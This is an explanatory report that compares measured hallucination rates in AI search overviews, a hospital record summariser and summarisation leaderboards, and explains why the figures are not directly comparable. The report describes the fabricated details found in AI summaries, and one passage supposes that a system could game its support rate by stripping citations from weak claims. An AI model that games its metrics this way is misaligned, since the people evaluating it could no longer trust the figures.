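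The two teams' different rules for missing pages can't explain the gap between their results, and probably narrowed it. When a cited page was unreadable, Agnoli and colleagues kept the statement if another cited page supported it and dropped it if none did, which removed possible failures but kept successes. Xu and colleagues left claims in the count even if their support might have been on a social media page.

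The 43.3% covers only statements with citations, whereas the 11.0% includes claims that had no citation of their own. Agnoli and colleagues found that 20.8% of all statements in the health Overviews were factual claims with no citation. Overviews that cited nothing were more common for high-risk questions (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%). A system could raise its support rate by removing citations from its weakest statements, so a support rate for cited statements should be reported with the share of uncited ones.

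They also graded the Overviews against physician-written criteria and found that medical accuracy was unrelated to how well the cited pages supported the text.

### Summaries of hospital records

Hospitals have begun to use summarisers on patients' records, where an invented detail could affect treatment. Bodanki, Capone and colleagues studied one such tool, Epic's IP Insights, in a group of seven hospitals. According to Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026), they collected 706 summaries and built an automated detector that splits each summary into small units. They developed the detector on 30 summaries, tested it against physicians' judgments on five more, and ran it on the remaining 671, where it flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units as hallucinated.

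That is about 60 units per summary, seven of them flagged. If the errors were independent, almost every summary of this length would contain at least one flagged unit.

Yesil Science describes the flagged units as fabricated, but the physicians reviewed only a small sample. The detector agreed with them on 286 of 295 units. If the other summaries followed the same pattern, the true rate would be about three percentage points lower if all nine disagreements were false alarms, or about three points higher if all were missed errors. The uncertainty is probably larger, because the 295 units came from only five summaries, and a detector may do unusually well or badly on a particular patient's record.

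The tool also used only 5.8% of the available notes on average. This could cause omissions, and it makes unsupported details harder to define. When a summary mentions an allergy that appears only in a note the tool didn't use, a detector would flag it as unsupported if it searched only the tool's input, but not if it searched the full record.

Checking one summary doesn't guarantee that the next one will be safe, even for the same patient. When the researchers generated summaries again, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning, so a physician who has approved one summary may have to check different claims in the next.

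All of these rates give every error the same weight, so two summarisers with the same rate can pose very different risks. In a medical summary, a wrong drug dose matters far more than a wrong appointment time. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, therefore propose classifying the errors in medical summaries and then assessing the harm they could do. The researchers work at Tortus AI, a London company, and designed the framework around their own system for generating documents, so they have a stake in the results too.

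### Which rates are comparable?

The table lists each measurement with its unit and judge. For Vectara and Google DeepMind, it gives the results for particular models.

| Measurement | Unit | Sample | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, November 2025 | Whole summary | 7,731 articles | Vectara's own checker | 3.3% failed (Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite), 13.6% failed (Gemini 3 Pro) |
| Google DeepMind, December 2024 | Whole response | 1,719 requests | Several language models | 16.4% short of a perfect score (best model) |
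| Xu and colleagues, spring 2026 | Claim | 98,020 claims | Grok 4.1 Fast | 11.0% unsupported |
| Agnoli and colleagues, September 2026 | Cited statement | 12,175 statements | HallOumi, corrected | 43.3% unsupported |
| Hospital study, 2026 | Small unit of content | 40,452 units | Purpose-built detector | 11.8% flagged |

Gemini 3 Pro probably has a much lower error rate than AI Overviews, even though its figure is 13.6% and theirs is 11.0%, because its figure is a share of summaries rather than claims. If its summaries had ten claims each and the checker caught every error, 13.6% of summaries would correspond to about 1.5% of claims. The tasks also differ. Vectara gave models a single article to summarise, while Google's system had to find several web pages and combine them.

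The rates of 11.0% and 11.8% are measured in similar units, but their closeness is probably a coincidence. One comes from public web searches and the other from patients' records, and a different rule for vague claims or unread pages would have changed the web-search rate by several points.

### Are the rates falling?

Current systems almost certainly write unsupported details less often than older ones did. The best system that Maynez and colleagues tested in 2020 wrote unfaithful summaries of BBC articles 73% of the time, even though each summary was only one sentence long. Vectara measured rates of 3% to 14% on longer texts. People judged the 2020 summaries and may have been stricter than an automatic checker would be, but that is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

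The last few years are harder to judge because Vectara changed both the articles and the prompt in its test between 2023 and 2025. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) gave GPT-4 a rate of 3.0%, GPT-3.5 Turbo 3.5% and Llama 2 70B 5.1%. In 2025, GPT-5's rate was more than 10%. When Vectara retested models from the old leaderboard on the new articles, their rates were much higher than before, so the harder test explains at least part of the rise in the rates of OpenAI's models.

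Within a single test, more capable systems evidently don't always write more faithful summaries. In the collection by Ding and colleagues, about 6% of GPT-5's sentences were unfaithful, compared with an average of 15% for all the systems. But on Vectara's new articles, Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, an older and smaller model from the same company.

Progress makes the trend hard to follow. Vectara replaced its original test partly because the leading models' scores were all near the top and too close together to tell the models apart. Each time a benchmark developer replaces a test for this reason, the published rates jump, even if the models are still improving.
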